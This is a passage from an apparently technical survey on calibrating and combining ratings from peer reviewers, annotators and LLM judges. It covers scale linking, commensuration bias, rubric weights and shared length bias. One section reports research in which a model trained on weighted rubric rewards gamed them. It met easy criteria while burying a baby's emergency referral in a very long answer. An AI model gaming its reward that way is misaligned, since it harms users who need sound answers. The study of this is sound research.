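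$$\min_{q,f,\varepsilon} \sum_{i,j} \varepsilon_{ij}^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_{ij} = f_j(q_i + \varepsilon_{ij}), \quad f_j \in \mathcal{H}.$$

The class $\mathcal{H}$ contains the scoring functions that the organizers consider possible. If they assume only that scores rise with perceived quality, a reviewer's perceived qualities must have the same order as the scores. If they assume linear functions, the gaps between perceived qualities must also be proportional to the gaps between scores, so a reviewer who gives scores of 4, 6 and 7 must see the first gap as twice the second. Organizers can also assume convex or concave functions, or vary the assumptions by reviewer. Requiring a minimum gap between perceived qualities rules out the useless solution in which all papers are equally good. Because the error is inside $f_j$, all these versions are convex programs, which standard software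 solves in seconds.

Using a straight line to convert one reviewer's scores to another's scale requires two shared items. Suppose reviewer 1 gives A an 8, B a 6 and C a 4, while reviewer 2 gives B a 7, C a 6 and D a 5. Both scored B and C, and the gap between them is 2 points for reviewer 1 and 1 point for reviewer 2. One of reviewer 2's points therefore equals two of reviewer 1's, so D would be a 2 on reviewer 1's scale. If they had shared only C, we would know that D was below 4 on that scale, but not how far below.

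Once two reviewers share two items, the method can treat them as one reviewer who has scored everything either of them scored. A third reviewer can join by sharing two items with this group, even if they share only one with each member. Tan and colleagues call the result double connectivity. They prove that, when each reviewer's scores are a straight-line function of quality with no error, the scores determine all the qualities, up to a common shift and rescaling, exactly when merging produces a group that has scored every item. If merging stops before then, they suggest asking reviewers in one group for two extra reviews of papers from another.

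In simulation, the task was to find the best 10% of 1,000 papers from the scores of 1,000 reviewers who each rated five. Plain averages found 39% of those papers and the straight-line version found 80%, compared with 72% for the better of two earlier methods. But the simulated scores were less noisy, relative to paper quality, than real ones from NeurIPS 2014. The simulated errors had a standard deviation of 0.5, against 1.2 for quality, while at NeurIPS the two standard deviations were about equal. The method was also tested on real homework that students had graded for each other, with teaching assistants' grades as the truth. There the straight-line version picked the top half with 82.2% precision, compared with 80.9% for plain averages. The version that assumed only increasing functions did worse than averaging, at 78.5%. So far, any benefit for merging annotators' ratings is inferred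 by analogy.

### The ICLR topic audit

Conferences combine scores from different pools every year. ICLR sends papers on different topics to groups of reviewers that overlap only partly, and it has no designed procedure for putting their scores on one scale. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examines 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026. The papers' quality could not be observed, so the study tests whether papers with the same average score had the same chance of acceptance regardless of topic.

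Knowing a paper's topic helped predict whether it was accepted, even after accounting for its score and year. A strict version of this test counted each of 48,800 decided papers once and fitted a separate score curve for each year. The test statistic was 180, compared with an expected average of 146 if topic made no difference (p = 0.028), so the evidence is moderate. Also accounting for reviewers' confidence, their disagreement and the length of their reviews did not weaken it.

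In 2026, among papers scoring near 5, the median gap in acceptance rate between two topics was 6.18 percentage points. Some of this gap is due to chance. The audit required at least 50 papers per topic for comparisons at one score. If two topics of that size had the same true acceptance rate of 30%, their observed rates would differ by more than 6 points about half the time. Chance would produce smaller gaps between larger topics, but the joint test is better evidence of a real difference than the size of the gap.

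Among papers scoring near 5 in the audit, acceptance rates averaged 52.6% in the five topics with the highest rates and 6.6% in the five with the lowest, an eightfold difference. Xu and colleagues stress that this is the maximum they observed, not a typical effect, because choosing the extremes exaggerates the contrast. The comparison also pools all six years. The score at which a paper had an even chance of acceptance fell by 0.33 to 1.09 points in the 14 areas with data from 2024 to 2026, so a topic with most of its papers in 2026 would look favored at a score of 5.

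These are observational data from one conference. Xu and colleagues tried to repeat the audit on NeurIPS 2024, but the public reviews covered 4,562 accepted papers and only 268 rejected ones. Without a measure of true quality, the audit also can't show who is responsible for the gaps. Reviewers of one topic may be strict and area chairs may rightly correct for it, or area chairs may hold equally good papers to different standards.

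Standardizing scores within each area left 79% of the spread in acceptance rates between areas. Removing all of the spread would still not have made the scores comparable, because standardizing by area, like subtracting each rater's own average, assumes that every group of papers is equally good.

### Preference data from several sources

The dataset in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which has more than 40,000 labelled pairs, matches the two-pool example almost exactly. Scale AI supplied the annotators for general, science and coding prompts, and Translated supplied those for prompts in languages other than English. Scale AI's annotators most often called one response "better", while Translated's labels clustered around "slightly better" or no preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its annotators to give stronger judgments, or that the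 multilingual prompts may be easier and produce more similar responses, but they cannot separate the two explanations.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the multilingual prompts are easy because they come from ShareGPT, an older collection of conversations with ChatGPT. But the coding prompts also come from ShareGPT, and Scale AI's annotators gave strong judgments on those. This slightly favors the vendor explanation, although coding answers may differ more clearly in quality.

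The difference matters most to developers who train on preference strength, because a loss scaled by strength would give Scale AI's pairs more weight. Using only binary choices avoids this, but it doesn't remove any difference in how sharply the pools distinguish better responses from worse ones.

Pairwise data also don't put scores for different prompts on a common scale, even within one pool of raters. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, so no comparison directly links a piece of code to a poem. Adding a constant to every reward for one prompt leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, so that constant can differ from prompt to prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that Bradley-Terry scores can be meaningfully compared only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. A developer who applies one reward cutoff to both coding and writing responses is therefore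 relying on the network to have generalized in a way that makes their scores comparable.

LLM judges have the same problem, but linking them is cheap because every judge can score every item. Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, had six models score the same software tasks in eight languages. GPT-4o's scores averaged 36 points out of 100 above GPT-5.4's in English and 11 points below them in Spanish. Their correction compares judge $b$'s average score in language $\ell$, written $m_{b\ell}$, with a prediction from three broader averages: the judge's across all languages ($m_b$), the language's across all judges ($m_\ell$) and the average of all scores ($m$). The difference is

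$$d_{b\ell} = m_{b\ell} - (m_b + m_\ell - m).$$

The correction subtracts this amount from the judge's scores in that language. Suppose judge 1 averages 70 in English and 60 in Swahili, and judge 2 averages 65 in both. After the correction, both judges average 67.5 in English and 62.5 in Swahili. The remaining 5-point gap may exist because the Swahili responses are worse or because both judges underrate Swahili. Telling which requires evidence from outside the panel, such as human labels.

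Mahmood and colleagues also tested the correction on preference data. It raised agreement with human preferences from 68.7% to 76.6%, with five judges and 1,500 items in each of seven languages. The correction assumes that a judge's unusual scores in one language are bias. If the judge is better at assessing that language, the correction removes useful information.

### Common items and rotating raters

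Educational testing has a standard design for linking two groups. The groups take different tests that share some questions, and the shared questions are used to put both tests on one scale (*Fair Grading Algorithms for Randomized Exams*, 2023). An annotation project could likewise mix the same anchor responses into every pool's work without marking them as anchors. The anchors should range from poor to excellent, because a rater's slope is hard to estimate from two anchors of nearly equal quality.

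For comparisons, the anchors would be pairs of responses, some close in quality and some far apart. If one pool splits 80 to 20 on a pair and another splits 60 to 40, the Bradley-Terry model implies that the first pool is about 3.4 times as sensitive to differences in quality, provided that both value the same things in a response. A set of such pairs would show whether the ratio holds generally or the pools have different tastes. Linking rewards across prompts would require other data, such as ratings on a common scale or direct comparisons between answers to different prompts.

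Anchors work less well across languages and specialties. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a five-country dataset for which professional translators translated 1,146 English prompts into the study's other languages. This gives annotators in different countries the same prompts, but a response may read better in one language than in another. MacKay and colleagues add that a common set of items works poorly for a panel when no assessor has the expertise to judge them all. Raters who rotate between pools can connect them instead. A bilingual annotator can work in two language pools, and a programmer with a science degree can work on both code and physics. A chain of such raters can link domains that no single person could cover, although the error grows with every link.

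In *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026), human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of job interviews conducted by an AI agent. One reviewer worked alone until late May, when a second joined and took about half of each batch. This overlap made it possible to compare the two, and the second reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower on the same batches. This strictness hid an improvement in the agent. Raw scores barely changed between March and August, but they rose by 0.53 standard deviations after adjustment for the reviewers.

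The two reviewers mostly rated different recordings from the same batches, so the adjustment assumes that neither got harder interviews. A single offset for both measures would also have been too crude, because the reviewers' scores differed by 1.40 standard deviations on the agent's response delays but only 0.13 on conversation structure. Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two raters and keeping at least one rater on all batches. They count each new version of an LLM judge as a new rater, so a developer who upgrades a judge should run the old and new versions on the same items.

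### Weighting whole sources

Many datasets already exist without such links. A developer can still estimate how much each source helps on a small set of trusted labels. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) do this by giving every training pair its own weight. They train a reward model on the weighted pairs and measure its loss on the trusted set. They then differentiate through the training steps to calculate how slightly increasing each pair's weight would change that loss, adjust the weights and repeat.

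The main training data were 155,577 choices by users of Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The trusted labels came from experts and from mathematics problems with checked answers. On held-out pairs from the trusted sources, weighting reduced the Bradley-Terry loss from 0.663 to 0.557. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned little that applied to these technical questions.

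Adding 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash to 45,000 human labels brought no improvement when all pairs counted equally, but with learned weights the mixture did better than either source alone. Weights learned with a 0.5-billion-parameter model also transferred to a 7-billion-parameter one, so the compute-intensive step of learning them needs only a small model.

This weighting does not make the sources comparable. A pair may get a low weight because its label is careless or because its topic is irrelevant, and weighting cannot correct a wrong label. The trusted set becomes the standard, including any bias of the people who labelled it. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) instead corrects for systematic differences between AI and human labels during training, which also makes the human labels the standard.

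Weights based on general quality signals have done much worse. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) tested more than ten such signals on six preference datasets, including annotators' English proficiency and the number of reviews a response had received. The best signal changed the loss by no more than 0.0002 on four datasets, and weighting made the results worse on the other two. Driss and colleagues' weights may do better because they depend on how each pair affects performance on the trusted set.

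## Commensuration bias and the weighing of criteria

Two raters who use the same scale and agree on the strengths and weaknesses of two responses can still prefer different ones if they weigh the criteria differently. Suppose both give response A a 9 for correctness and a 5 for clarity, and response B a 6 for correctness and a 9 for clarity. If rater 1 weights correctness at 0.7 and clarity at 0.3, and rater 2 does the reverse, rater 1 will prefer A and rater 2 will prefer B.

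| | Correctness | Clarity | Rater 1's overall score | Rater 2's overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 6.9 | 8.1 |

This is commensuration bias, a term that Kitch and Shah trace to the philosopher Carole Lee. Calibration can't remove it, because calibration doesn't change each rater's ranking, and these two rankings are opposite. Asking for comparisons instead of ratings doesn't remove it either.

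*JudgeProfile* (2026), which studies LLM judges, separates perception (how a judge compares two responses on each attribute) from prioritization (how much each attribute counts). The raters above differ only in prioritization. Telling the two apart requires scores for each criterion as well as an overall judgment, and most preference data contain only the overall judgment.

### Prescribed weights at AAAI 2013

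One remedy is to tell raters how to combine the criteria. *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2018) describes how the organizers of the 2013 AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence tried this. Reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 6 on eight criteria. The organizers wanted exciting but imperfect papers to beat safe but solid ones, so they gave reviewers detailed instructions for turning the eight scores into a recommendation. A "strong accept", for example, required a 5 or 6 on at least one criterion and no 1 on any.

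Under that rule, a paper with a 5 for clarity and a 2 for everything else deserved a strong accept. Many reviewers ignored the instructions. Eight criteria with six levels each allow almost 1.7 million combinations, so it is hard to write a short rule that gives a sensible answer for all of them.

### Learning one function from all the reviews

Noothigattu and colleagues propose learning the rule from the reviews. Each review pairs the criteria scores $x_{ia}$ that reviewer $i$ gave paper $a$ with the overall rating $y_{ia}$. They fit a function $f$ that predicts the overall rating from the criteria scores, assuming only that a higher score on a criterion never lowers the result. They use one function for all reviewers because a single reviewer writes too few reviews to fit a separate one. The function's output then replaces each reviewer's overall rating.

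The function minimizes the $L(p,q)$ loss:

$$\left[\sum_i \Big(\sum_a |y_{ia}-f(x_{ia})|^p\Big)^{q/p}\right]^{1/q}.$$

The inner sum combines one reviewer's errors across papers, and the outer sum combines the reviewers' totals. Higher values of $p$ and $q$ give large errors more influence. If several functions fit equally well, the method picks the one with the smallest sum of squared outputs.

Peer review offers no ground truth for choosing $p$ and $q$. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore turn to social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, and require three properties, or axioms:

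- **Consensus:** if all reviewers give a paper the same overall rating, the function gives it that rating too.
- **Efficiency:** if paper A's ratings, sorted from highest to lowest, are each at least as high as paper B's, then A's result is at least as high as B's.
- **Strategyproofness:** no reviewer can bring the results closer to their own opinion by misreporting their ratings.

They state these axioms for a simplified case in which every reviewer reviews every paper and all agree on the criteria scores. In that case, only $p=q=1$ satisfies all three.

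With $p=q=1$, the loss is the sum of all absolute errors, and the best value for each paper is the median of its overall ratings (the lower of the two middle ratings if their number is even). The median meets the first two axioms easily. It also resists manipulation, because a reviewer whose rating is already below the median can't pull it down by going lower. All other choices fail at least one axiom:

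- If $q$ is greater than 1, reviewers can gain by exaggerating. When two reviewers rate a paper 1 and 0, the result is 0.5. If the first reviewer reports 2 instead, the result rises to 1, which is what that reviewer wanted.
- If $q=1$ and $p$ is greater than 1 but finite, a paper with better ratings can get a worse result. Suppose three reviewers rate one paper 2, 0 and 0 and another 0, 1 and 0. With $p=2$, the first paper gets 0.25 and the second gets 0.30.
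- If $q=1$ and $p$ is infinite, only each reviewer's largest error counts. Suppose one reviewer rates two papers 0 and 1, and another rates them 2 and 1. The method then gives the second paper 0.5, although both reviewers gave it a 1.

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the method on 9,197 reviews of 2,380 papers from the 2017 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Reviewers had scored each paper from 1 to 10 on five criteria and given an overall recommendation on the same scale. The researchers took the median of the function's ratings for each paper and selected as many papers as the conference had accepted. Their selection included 79.2% of the 649 accepted papers, so the method would have replaced about 135 of them.

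Commensuration bias can't explain all of these changes. The decision-makers could consider more than the scores, and using medians would change some outcomes by itself. The function's ratings were close to the reviewers' own, with an average gap of 0.47 points, but this understates the disagreement because the function was fit to the same reviews. Noothigattu and colleagues believe their list is better because it reflects the community's opinion, but the overlap can't show that it is better.

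### Objections to the median

Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2022) argue in *No Agreement Without Loss* that the median ignores clear differences. If four reviewers rate one paper 8, 8, 3 and 8 and another 8, 8, 9 and 8, the median gives both an 8. They propose a further axiom, consistency, which requires the second paper to get a higher result. The mean satisfies this axiom, but they prove that no continuous method can satisfy consensus, consistency and strategyproofness together. Roughly, if every rating affects the result, a reviewer who finds the result too high can lower it by reporting a lower rating.

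Barceló and colleagues raise a more serious objection to the simplified case. If reviewers agree on all the criteria scores, those scores have no effect on the results, which are medians of the overall ratings. The axioms therefore support $p=q=1$ in a setting where the method does not need the criteria. When reviewers disagree about the criteria, as they do at real conferences, the original axioms fail for all finite $p$ and $q$. Barceló and colleagues recover consensus and efficiency by rewriting the axioms to account for the criteria scores, but strategyproofness still fails.

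A small change in one criterion score can also change the results sharply. Suppose there is only one criterion, and reviewer 1 gives paper B a 5.9 on it and an 8 overall, while two other reviewers give paper A a 6 on it and a 4 overall. A function that never decreases can't map 5.9 to 8 and 6 to 4, so with $p=q=1$ the fitted function maps both to 4. If reviewer 1 changes the 5.9 to 6.1, the conflict disappears and the function maps that score to 8. Real criteria scores are usually whole numbers, which rules out such tiny changes, but a one-point change can still have an outsized effect.

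The organizers of AAAI 2022 used the method to identify reviews with large commensuration bias. A jump does less harm in this use than it would if they had used the new ratings to decide which papers to accept.

Barceló and colleagues sketch an alternative that fits a weighted sum to each reviewer's ratings and then combines the weights. This removes the jumps but violates consensus. It also needs more reviews from each person than most reviewers write. With five criteria, each reviewer's function has six unknowns, and only seven of the 1,725 reviewers in the IJCAI data reviewed more than eight papers. By analogy, the approach would suit annotators who score hundreds of responses on several criteria.

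### Why weighted sums can mislead

A weighted sum is the most common model of how people combine criteria. Kitch and Shah prove that its weights can make the wrong criterion look more important when the criteria interact. Suppose raters give a response a 1 if it is both correct and clear, and a 0 otherwise, so the two criteria matter equally. Out of 90 responses, 10 are both correct and clear, 30 are only correct, 10 are only clear and 40 are neither. Ordinary linear regression then gives correctness a weight of 0.23 and clarity a weight of 0.48. Clarity looks twice as important only because the sample contains more responses that are correct but unclear than responses that are clear but incorrect.

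They also prove that even sums with transformed scores and interaction terms can't represent some ways of combining criteria. In the worst case, the error is as bad as random guessing "up to a constant factor". In their proof that constant is only about 0.00005, on a scale where the largest possible error is 1. So the theorem shows that more data won't always eliminate the error, but it doesn't show that the error is large in practice.

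Their own method starts from isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting function that never decreases in any criterion. (The Isotonic Mechanism applies a similar constraint to an author's ranking.) With few reviews, such a flexible function can fit noise, so they add a penalty for departing from a weighted sum:

$$\min_{f,\,g}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\big(f(x_j)-y_j\big)^2+\frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal X|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal X}\big(f(x)-g(x)\big)^2.$$

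Here $f$ is the isotonic function, $g$ is a weighted sum, $N$ is the number of reviews, and $\mathcal X$ is the set of distinct combinations of criteria scores in the data. At $\lambda=0$ the function can take any increasing shape, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches a weighted sum. The method fits the function on three quarters of the data for many values of $\lambda$, picks the value whose fit best predicts the remaining quarter, and refits on all the data. Because it minimizes squared error, the method gives a better estimate but is no longer strategyproof.

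On Tripadvisor hotel ratings, the flexible method reduced the error in predicting overall ratings by 8% to 12% compared with linear regression. Most of the remaining error is noise that no function of the criteria could remove. After subtracting an estimate of that noise, Kitch and Shah find a reduction of 54% to 69%. A weighted sum may therefore be enough for a developer who only wants to predict ratings. The flexible method helps more when the developer wants to know what raters value.

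### The estimate for ICLR 2026

Kitch and Shah then applied the method to the ICLR 2026 reviews. Reviewers scored soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4, and gave an overall rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Contribution accounted for 47% of the criteria's predictive power. An extra point on one criterion raised the overall rating by about 0.4 points when the other criteria were at 1 or 2, but by about 1.2 when they were at 3 or 4. Of the values tried, $\lambda=0$ fit the data best, and a pure weighted sum gave the worst predictions.

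They measured commensuration bias as the gap between a review's overall rating and the function's rating. The gap averaged 0.9 points and exceeded 3 points for 1% of reviews. To see how this might affect decisions, they simulated a conference that accepts the 29% of papers with the highest average ratings. Replacing every reviewer's rating with the function's rating changed nearly 16% of the decisions.

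Kitch and Shah acknowledge that real area chairs do not follow a strict cutoff, and that a reviewer may have a good reason for departing from the function, such as a strength or flaw that none of the three criteria covers. Rounding and random error also add to the gap. Reviewers could give only even numbers, while the function can give any number. If the function's ratings were spread evenly between the permitted values, rounding alone would produce an average gap of 0.5 points. The 16% therefore reflects everything in the ratings that the criteria scores do not explain, and differences in weighting account for an unknown part of it.

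Many papers were also close to the cutoff. In the same simulation, changing one randomly chosen reviewer's rating by one level would have reversed the decision on about 30% of papers.

### Reward models with several attributes

Some reward models score several attributes of a response separately. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes one in which a shared network feeds several output layers. One layer learns overall preference from comparisons, and the others learn to score attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and coherence. The overall preference layer has to infer from the raters' choices how much each attribute counts. If the raters weigh the attributes differently, it learns a mixture of their weightings that may not match any one rater's.

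There is some direct evidence that annotators weigh attributes differently. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators compared texts from different language models on several dimensions and gave an overall preference. Regressions showed that different dimensions drove different annotators' overall choices. Most annotators were fairly consistent with themselves. For six of the seven, the kappa between overall preference and the most closely related dimension was 0.47 to 0.83. Seven people are too few to show how common each pattern is, but the study measures the effect on preference data rather than relying on analogy.

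Instructions may narrow these differences. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues told annotators to focus on substance, then used a language model to classify the reasons annotators gave for their choices. Factors close to the dataset's attributes appeared in 90.1% of the explanations, stylistic factors in 5.9%, and factors related to flattery or agreement with the user in 1.4%. This suggests annotators understood which criteria should count. But people can omit or fail to notice what influenced them, and a list of reasons does not show how much each one mattered.

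Replacing annotators with one LLM judge does not necessarily solve the problem, even though the same model makes every judgment. Kitch and Shah compared human reviews of ICLR 2024 papers with reviews by two language models. For GPT-4o, the squared error that no function of the criteria could remove was 0.32, compared with 1.25 for people and 1.14 for Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4o was therefore much more consistent than people, but Llama was not. When the researchers applied each model's learned function to the human reviewers' criteria scores, GPT-4o's results typically differed from the human function's by about 1 point on a 10-point scale, and Llama's by about 2.3.

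An LLM judge's overall verdict may also have little to do with its own criteria scores. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites measurements in which these scores explained from 10% (DeepSeek-R1-32B) to 74% (GPT-4o mini) of the variance in the verdict. If the scores explain only 10% of the variance, no choice of weights can make the judge's reasoning transparent.

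### Rubrics and explicit weights

Rubric-based rewards make the weights explicit. A rubric is a checklist of criteria for a response. An LLM judge checks each criterion, and the reward is usually a weighted sum,

$$R=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight. This applies one set of weights to every response, as the organizers of AAAI 2013 had hoped their reviewers would do. But someone still has to choose a rule that gives sensible results.

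Equal weights often don't reflect how much each criterion matters. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives an example in which one response correctly names Paris as the capital of France and another gets the capital wrong. The wrong answer scores higher because its heading and friendly closing together outweigh factual correctness.

Equal weights do not guarantee that criteria have equal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that give each criterion a continuous score. It defines a criterion's gain $\Delta_k$ as the difference between the judge's average score for responses that meet the criterion and for those that don't. The criterion's influence on the expected reward is its weight times its gain, $w_k\Delta_k$. If a judge's gain is 8 points on tone but only 2 on accuracy, tone has four times the influence at equal weights.

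Rescaling every criterion to the same gain can make the reward less accurate. When Fan and colleagues did this using the true labels, the share of response groups that the reward ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. A small gain often means that the judge can barely assess the criterion, so rescaling amplifies the judge's errors. They had more success limiting how far any single criterion could separate two responses.

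Developers can also learn the weights from human preferences. In *EcomWriteBench* (2026), a benchmark of writing tasks for online shops, one set of weights for all tasks agreed with held-out human preferences 85.2% of the time. Agreement rose to 87.1% with separate weights for each category of task, and to 89.0% with separate weights for each task. The right weights seem to depend on the task. NeurIPS similarly asks reviewers to judge theory papers differently from experimental ones.

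*From Structure to Validity* (2026) found much less benefit from weighting. It kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed and varied only how the verdicts were combined. None of the alternatives consistently improved accuracy. Its importance scores came from the language model that wrote the rubric, while *EcomWriteBench* learned its weights from people's choices. This may explain the different results, but the two papers also used different tasks and criteria.

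### When good marks cancel bad ones

A weighted sum lets a response make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests the effect of this in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to answer medical questions using rubric rewards. They measured coverage (the score on detailed criteria like those used in training) and appropriateness (the score on separate criteria written by physicians). An LLM judge scored both.

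| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |

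Training with a weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. The model learned to meet the easy criteria. Reminding a user to drink water is much easier than deciding correctly whether they need emergency care, and it may add as much to the score. When a user wrote that their baby had a fever, the model produced almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in text.

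The one reweighting tested did not help, though a much heavier weight on the critical criteria might have. Requiring all the criteria in a group to hold recovered about a third of the loss, with their wording unchanged. ICLR reviewers' ratings show a milder version of the same idea. An extra point counts for more when the rest of the paper is good, which a weighted sum can't express.

No reward in the table restored appropriateness to its level before training, and the results varied by field. The weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) proposes a more detailed alternative, a graph of which criteria depend on others, so that a response earns no credit for a step if it failed the prerequisite.

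A single holistic score did almost as well as the rewritten groups on medical questions, but *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that when a judge combines many criteria into one verdict, each has only a small effect on the result. With ten equally weighted criteria, a difference in originality contributes a tenth of its size to the overall gap, and differences on the other nine can easily hide it. Training on such verdicts gives the model a weak signal about any one criterion.

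### Who should set the weights

An expert in a subject may still weight a rubric's criteria badly. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared the weights in expert-written rubrics with the views of a panel of five expert personas, simulated by GPT-5.5, on which criteria were essential. In 10 of 48 rubrics, the criteria the panel considered less essential tended to carry more weight. This shows that human experts and a language model disagree about what matters, but it would take a panel of real experts to show who is right.

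Learning the weights from raters avoids relying on one author's weights, but the choice between mean and median can still decide the outcome. Suppose 60% of annotators weigh the criteria like rater 1 in the opening example and 40% like rater 2. The mean overall score is 7.16 for A and 7.38 for B, so B wins. The median is 7.8 for A and 6.9 for B, so A wins, as it would in a vote. The mean reflects how strongly the minority prefers B and the median does not, and more data would not settle which is fairer.

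Noothigattu and colleagues argue for the median partly because it prevents manipulation. That reason is weaker for paid annotators, who usually have no stake in which response wins. The mix of annotators matters as much as the formula. If the developer hired equal numbers of both kinds of annotator, the median would no longer clearly favor A. Using a learned average therefore involves choosing whose priorities count, even if nobody sets the weights explicitly.

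For some criteria, a developer may have good reason to overrule the average. If most annotators prefer a friendly wrong answer to a blunt correct one, a reward model that learns their weights will prefer it too. For matters of taste, a single function may be the wrong goal. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest learning separate functions for different communities, such as theoretical and applied researchers, but leave open how to do this efficiently. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) goes further and derives a separate rubric from each user's history. It then weights each user's criteria equally, so the user's priorities affect which criteria appear but not how much each one counts. The section on disagreement that is not error covers whether such differences are errors at all.

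A learned function can also be useful without replacing anyone's judgment. Kitch and Shah report that program chairs have alerted area chairs to reviews with large commensuration bias for closer examination. Similarly, an annotation project could collect criteria scores on a sample of its pairs and ask annotators to explain any overall choice that differs sharply from the function's output. An annotator might correct a slip, name a criterion that the form left out, or defend weighing the criteria differently.

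## Shared bias that averaging does not remove

A function learned from all the raters averages out their individual quirks but keeps whatever they have in common. If most of them overrate long answers, the function will too, and collecting more ratings of the same kind will only make it reproduce that mistake more precisely.

### What extra raters can't fix

Suppose $n$ raters score an item of quality $q$. Each makes the same error $b$ plus an independent error $e_j$ with mean zero and variance $s^2$, so $y_j = q + b + e_j$. The error of the average score is then $b + \bar e$. When we square this and take the expected value, the cross term vanishes because $\bar e$ is zero on average, which leaves

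$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar y-q)^2\big] = b^2+\frac{s^2}{n}.$$

*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* found a shared bias of 0.56 points on a 7-point scale in the experiment described in the next subsection. The study's variance estimates give an $s^2$ of about 1.1, including both the raters' offsets and their residuals.

| Raters | Shared part | Independent part | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
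| 1 | 0.31 | 1.10 | 1.41 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.65 |

The bias accounts for 22% of the squared error with one rater and 74% with ten. Adding more raters cannot bring the typical error below 0.56.

A bias that favors some items over others can also change the ranking, unlike equal leniency toward every item. Suppose item A is really 0.3 points better than item B, but raters overrate B by 0.56 points because of a feature that A lacks. If different people score the two items and their errors are normally distributed, adding raters makes the wrong ranking more likely. B gets the higher average 57% of the time with one rater per item, 62% with three and 71% with ten.

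### The padded reviews

*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* reports a randomized trial at NeurIPS 2022 that tested whether people rate a review higher just because it is longer. The researchers padded ten reviews of ten papers by hand. They repeated the form's headings as introductory sentences, copied the abstract or summary into other boxes, and wrote out the multiple-choice answers as text. This raised the mean length from 268 to 755 words without adding content. Each of 458 evaluators, none of whom had handled the paper, then rated either the original or the padded version of one review, chosen at random.

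The padded reviews scored 4.29 on average and the originals 3.73. Because the versions were assigned at random, we can conclude that the padding caused this difference of 0.56. In pairs of evaluators who rated different versions, the one with the padded version gave the higher score 64% of the time, counting each tie as half.

Evaluators also scored the padded reviews higher on all four criteria in the form. The largest increase, 0.83 on a 5-point scale, was for covering all the required aspects, although the padded reviews covered nothing new. Learning how raters weigh the criteria would therefore not remove this bias, because the criteria scores are biased too.

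The trial used only ten reviews, nearly tripled their length, and relied on volunteers who knew they were in some kind of experiment. People who had reviewed the paper themselves might have been less swayed by the added length. The 0.56-point effect is therefore good evidence that the bias exists, but it can't reliably predict how much one extra sentence would raise a score.

### Length in preference data

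Annotators' choices show a similar pattern, though most of the evidence is observational. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the responses people chose were longer on average than those they rejected, an effect it calls consistent but modest. This doesn't show whether people prefer length itself or the extra information that longer responses often contain.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* comes closer to a causal test on preference data. The researchers used a language model to rewrite responses so that they differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Averaged over the five features, having more of the feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. For length alone, the models tested preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time.

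One possible reason people rewarded padding at NeurIPS but not here is that these annotators saw both versions side by side, which makes empty words easy to spot, while each NeurIPS evaluator saw only one. If so, comparisons may offer some protection against length bias. But the two responses in an ordinary preference pair differ in many ways, so padding is harder to recognize than in two versions of the same text.

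The training data could still teach a reward model to favor such features. In 2,500 pairs from the training data for the reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, annotators chose the response with list formatting 65.5% of the time when the other had none. The formatted responses may also have been better, but the Bradley-Terry loss rewards the formatting either way if it helps predict the choice.

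### Raters with a stake in the answer

Authors at NeurIPS 2022 also rated the reviews of their own papers. They gave reviews that recommended rejection 1.41 points less, on the 7-point scale, than reviews that recommended acceptance. This finding is observational, since nobody assigned the recommendations at random, but the researchers controlled for several other explanations. They compared 418 pairs of reviews in which:

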